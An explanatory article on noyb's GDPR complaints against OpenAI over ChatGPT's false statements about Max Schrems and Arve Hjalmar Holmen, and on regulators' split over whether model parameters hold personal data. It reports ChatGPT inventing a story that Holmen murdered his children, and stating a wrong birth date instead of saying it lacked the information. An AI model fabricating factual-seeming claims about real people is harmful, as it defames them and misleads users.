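The privacy group noyb filed its first complaint against OpenAI with the Austrian regulator in April 2024, on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune that he was that person (*Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations*, 2024). According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for Schrems instead of responding that it didn't have the information. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying that it couldn't. It could block certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him.

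In effect, OpenAI was offering a crude form of abstention. The filter would block true information about a public figure along with one false date, and it might also block information about other people with the same name. If it looked only for his name, it might still let the false date through when a user asked when the founder of noyb was born.

Lukasz Olejnik, who had already complained to the Polish regulator, writes that OpenAI also tried at one point to comply with his requests by blocking the generation of data about him, which he calls "an obvious misunderstanding". Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* reports that the EDPB's task force noted that OpenAI suggests erasure to people when it finds rectification too technically complex. Erasure may satisfy Article 5, but people who make a request under Article 16 are asking for rectification.

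### The complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen

The second complaint concerned a much more damaging statement. Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), ChatGPT invented a story in which he had murdered two sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder a third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime, but the story correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and the number of sons he had. The age gap between the two boys was also about the same as between his real sons.

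Holmen contacted OpenAI and received a template reply. noyb then asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and "fine-tune" the model to produce accurate results about him. noyb also asked the regulator to limit the use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

By the time noyb filed the complaint, ChatGPT had begun searching the web when people asked about someone, and noyb acknowledges that the chatbot had stopped repeating the story. OpenAI relied on this change in its public response, saying that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT that had "since been enhanced with online search capabilities", according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. OpenAI added that it was still researching ways to reduce hallucinations.

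noyb considers this insufficient because the GDPR applies to data that a company processes internally as well as to data it shows to users. If the false story is still in the model, OpenAI has hidden it without correcting it. noyb argues that Holmen can't be sure it has gone unless OpenAI retrains the entire model.

The charge of masking here is that a false fact stays in the weights, which assumes that the weights held one. That is doubtful for the murder story. In October 2026 the privacy lawyers Meyerdierks and Jansen wrote in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that hallucinations are new information rather than copies of errors in the training data. Their claim is too general, since models also learn false statements from faulty pages. But it's hard to see what page could have taught a model that an unknown man had killed his children. The model more likely combined a Norwegian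 name with the usual contents of crime reports, and perhaps with a few true details it had stored.

If so, the model may contain no false fact about Holmen to rewrite, and the best fix might be to train it to decline to answer questions about people it has no information about. Search would not remove its tendency to make up stories about them.

The wrong date of birth could be a guess or an error learnt from the training text. If the model gave a different date each time, it was probably guessing. If it always gave the same one, it may have learnt the error, and noyb's objection would be stronger.

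The remedy noyb requested also doesn't entirely match its objection. Fine-tuning could stop the model from producing the story but leave much of what led to it in the weights, just as edited models can return to an old answer. To meet noyb's own standard, OpenAI would have to do more than show that the model answers the original question without repeating the story.

### What OpenAI says it can find and remove

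OpenAI explained its position in more detail in a separate case. In 2023 someone in the Netherlands asked the company for a copy of all their personal data that it had used in training, and complained that the reply was inadequate. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI explained that its training data are unstructured and that no index links them to particular people. OpenAI said it could search for a specific identifier that it had verified, such as an email address, but that this wouldn't find everything the data contain about someone. It had found no instance of this person's email address. It promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

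This goes further than blocking an output, because it affects what future models can store. But it doesn't change models that OpenAI has already trained, and filtering out an email address wouldn't remove a news article that gives the person's name and a wrong age. It also doesn't stop a model from making up stories. The Data Protection Commission treated the complaint as withdrawn after the complainant stopped responding, so it never had to decide whether these measures were enough. In any case, the complaint was about access to data and the right to object, not accuracy.

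### Whether a model's parameters contain personal data

noyb's argument about hidden data works only if the parameters can contain personal data in the legal sense. Regulators disagree about this.

Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, says in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a language model's parameters do not contain personal data. According to the paper, a model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its parameters record only how such fragments relate to one another. The EU's highest court has treated vehicle identification numbers and IP addresses as personal data because they point to a particular person or that person's property, which a fragment like "ller" does not do.

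The HmbBfDI accepts that attackers have extracted training data from some models, but doubts that this changes the legal position. Under the court's case law, a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate effort, and such attacks may fail both tests. Denmark's regulator had reached a similar conclusion in 2023. It compared a model to a statistical report, which isn't personal data even if it was compiled from personal data.

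The argument about fragments is weak. Any computer stores a name as a string of numbers, and what matters is whether someone can retrieve the information about the person. The HmbBfDI replies that nothing can restore the whole training text from a model the way a key restores an encrypted file. But a model can reveal a person's date of birth without the rest of the text, and no attack is needed if it does so in reply to an ordinary question. The authority also notes that a model's output can match real data by coincidence. Coincidence could explain the true details in Holmen's case, but not how a model could reliably give the right birthdays for many well-known people.

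The paper also states that nobody can adjust particular parameters without putting the whole model at risk. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), which argues that models can themselves be personal data, points out that researchers have altered specific facts in models. Even so, the Hamburg authority's concern about side effects has some basis, because many edits can damage a model.

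The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted five months later at the Irish regulator's request, concludes instead that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and that it can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. Regulators therefore have to assess each model separately. They can treat a model as anonymous only if, considering all the means someone might reasonably use, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

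The EDPB explicitly includes inaccurate data that a model has inferred statistically. This position fits the research on stored facts better than Hamburg's, and it may also cover some invented statements. Germany's federal commissioner has also moved away from Hamburg's view, saying in a press release that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word (BfDI, 2025).

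### What each position means for fixes

Neither document decides what a developer must do about a wrong birthday, but their reasoning has different consequences for each kind of fix:

| Fix | If the parameters contain no personal data (Hamburg) | If they contain personal data (possible under the EDPB's opinion) |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Deals with the only place where the law applies after training | Makes the data harder to obtain through queries, but leaves them in the model |
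| Editing or fine-tuning | Optional, as one way to correct the output | A possible way to correct the data, if the old statement doesn't come back |
| Retraining | Not needed to correct the existing model | A possible remedy, if it is proportionate |

Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, holds that the accuracy principle doesn't apply to the model itself, but that people can still demand rectification of a chatbot's output under Article 16. A filter that only blocks a wrong birthday doesn't meet that demand, because it doesn't provide the right date. A developer could provide it without changing the weights, by using search or adding the date to the prompt. On this view, changing only what the model expresses can be enough, as long as the answer is corrected when someone is entitled to a correction.

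The EDPB also lists filters among the measures that can reduce the effect on people when a company relies on its "legitimate interests" to justify using their data. It mentions post-training techniques that try to "remove or suppress" personal data, but doesn't say when suppression alone is enough. It notes that measures aimed at outputs may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to a model from extracting data. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's filter.

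The strongest remedies in the opinion are orders to erase a training set or the model, and regulators may consider whether retraining would be a less drastic solution. But that part of the opinion concerns companies that had no legal basis for training on the data. The Irish request was about the definition of personal data and the lawfulness of using them, so the EDPB didn't interpret the accuracy principle or Article 16. The opinion therefore doesn't require companies to retrain a model whenever it states someone's birthday incorrectly.

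### The complaints in late 2026

Both of noyb's complaints are still open. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" system, a single national regulator usually leads a case against a company that operates across Europe. OpenAI has its European base in Ireland, but noyb tried to avoid the one-stop-shop by arguing that OpenAI made the decisions about ChatGPT in the United States and that its Dublin office mainly handled sales.

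The cases still went to Ireland. The Austrian regulator first tried to settle the complaint about the date of birth, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The Irish regulator passed the complaint to one of its complaint-handling units in January 2025, and noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* case list still listed it as pending in October 2026. Ireland had also taken the lead in Holmen's case by June 2025, and noyb listed that case as pending in November 2026.

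Ireland's Data Protection Commission has published a good deal about AI in the meantime, but little that bears on these two complaints. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) has headings on transparency, legal basis, the right to object and data minimisation, but none on accuracy or rectification. It covers the Commission's work with companies outside formal complaints, so it doesn't indicate how the Commission will decide these two.

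Italy had moved faster, temporarily banning ChatGPT in 2023. Its conditions for lifting the ban included a way for people to have their data corrected or erased (Chiara, 2025). It later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR (PPC Land, *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*, 2026). The court found that Italy had no authority to judge the company, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Dataconomy reports that OpenAI has told Canadian regulators it will clarify how users can contest the accuracy of ChatGPT's information, but a clearer procedure doesn't guarantee a correction.

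None of these proceedings has decided whether suppressing a false output is enough. It is also unsettled whether ChatGPT's parameters contain personal data about either complainant, and whether an invented statement counts as personal data. Meyerdierks and Jansen argue that the last question depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The murder story probably counts as personal data under that test, because ChatGPT presented it as a news event and gave Holmen's full name.

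Regulators would still have to decide what counts as a "reasonable step". OpenAI's claim in 2024 that it couldn't correct a date may be less convincing now that chatbots routinely use search and researchers can train models to decline when they lack an answer. Retraining a large model to correct one date would be much harder to call reasonable. A regulator could therefore accept search or a narrow block as sufficient, even if it agreed with noyb that the false date was still in the weights.
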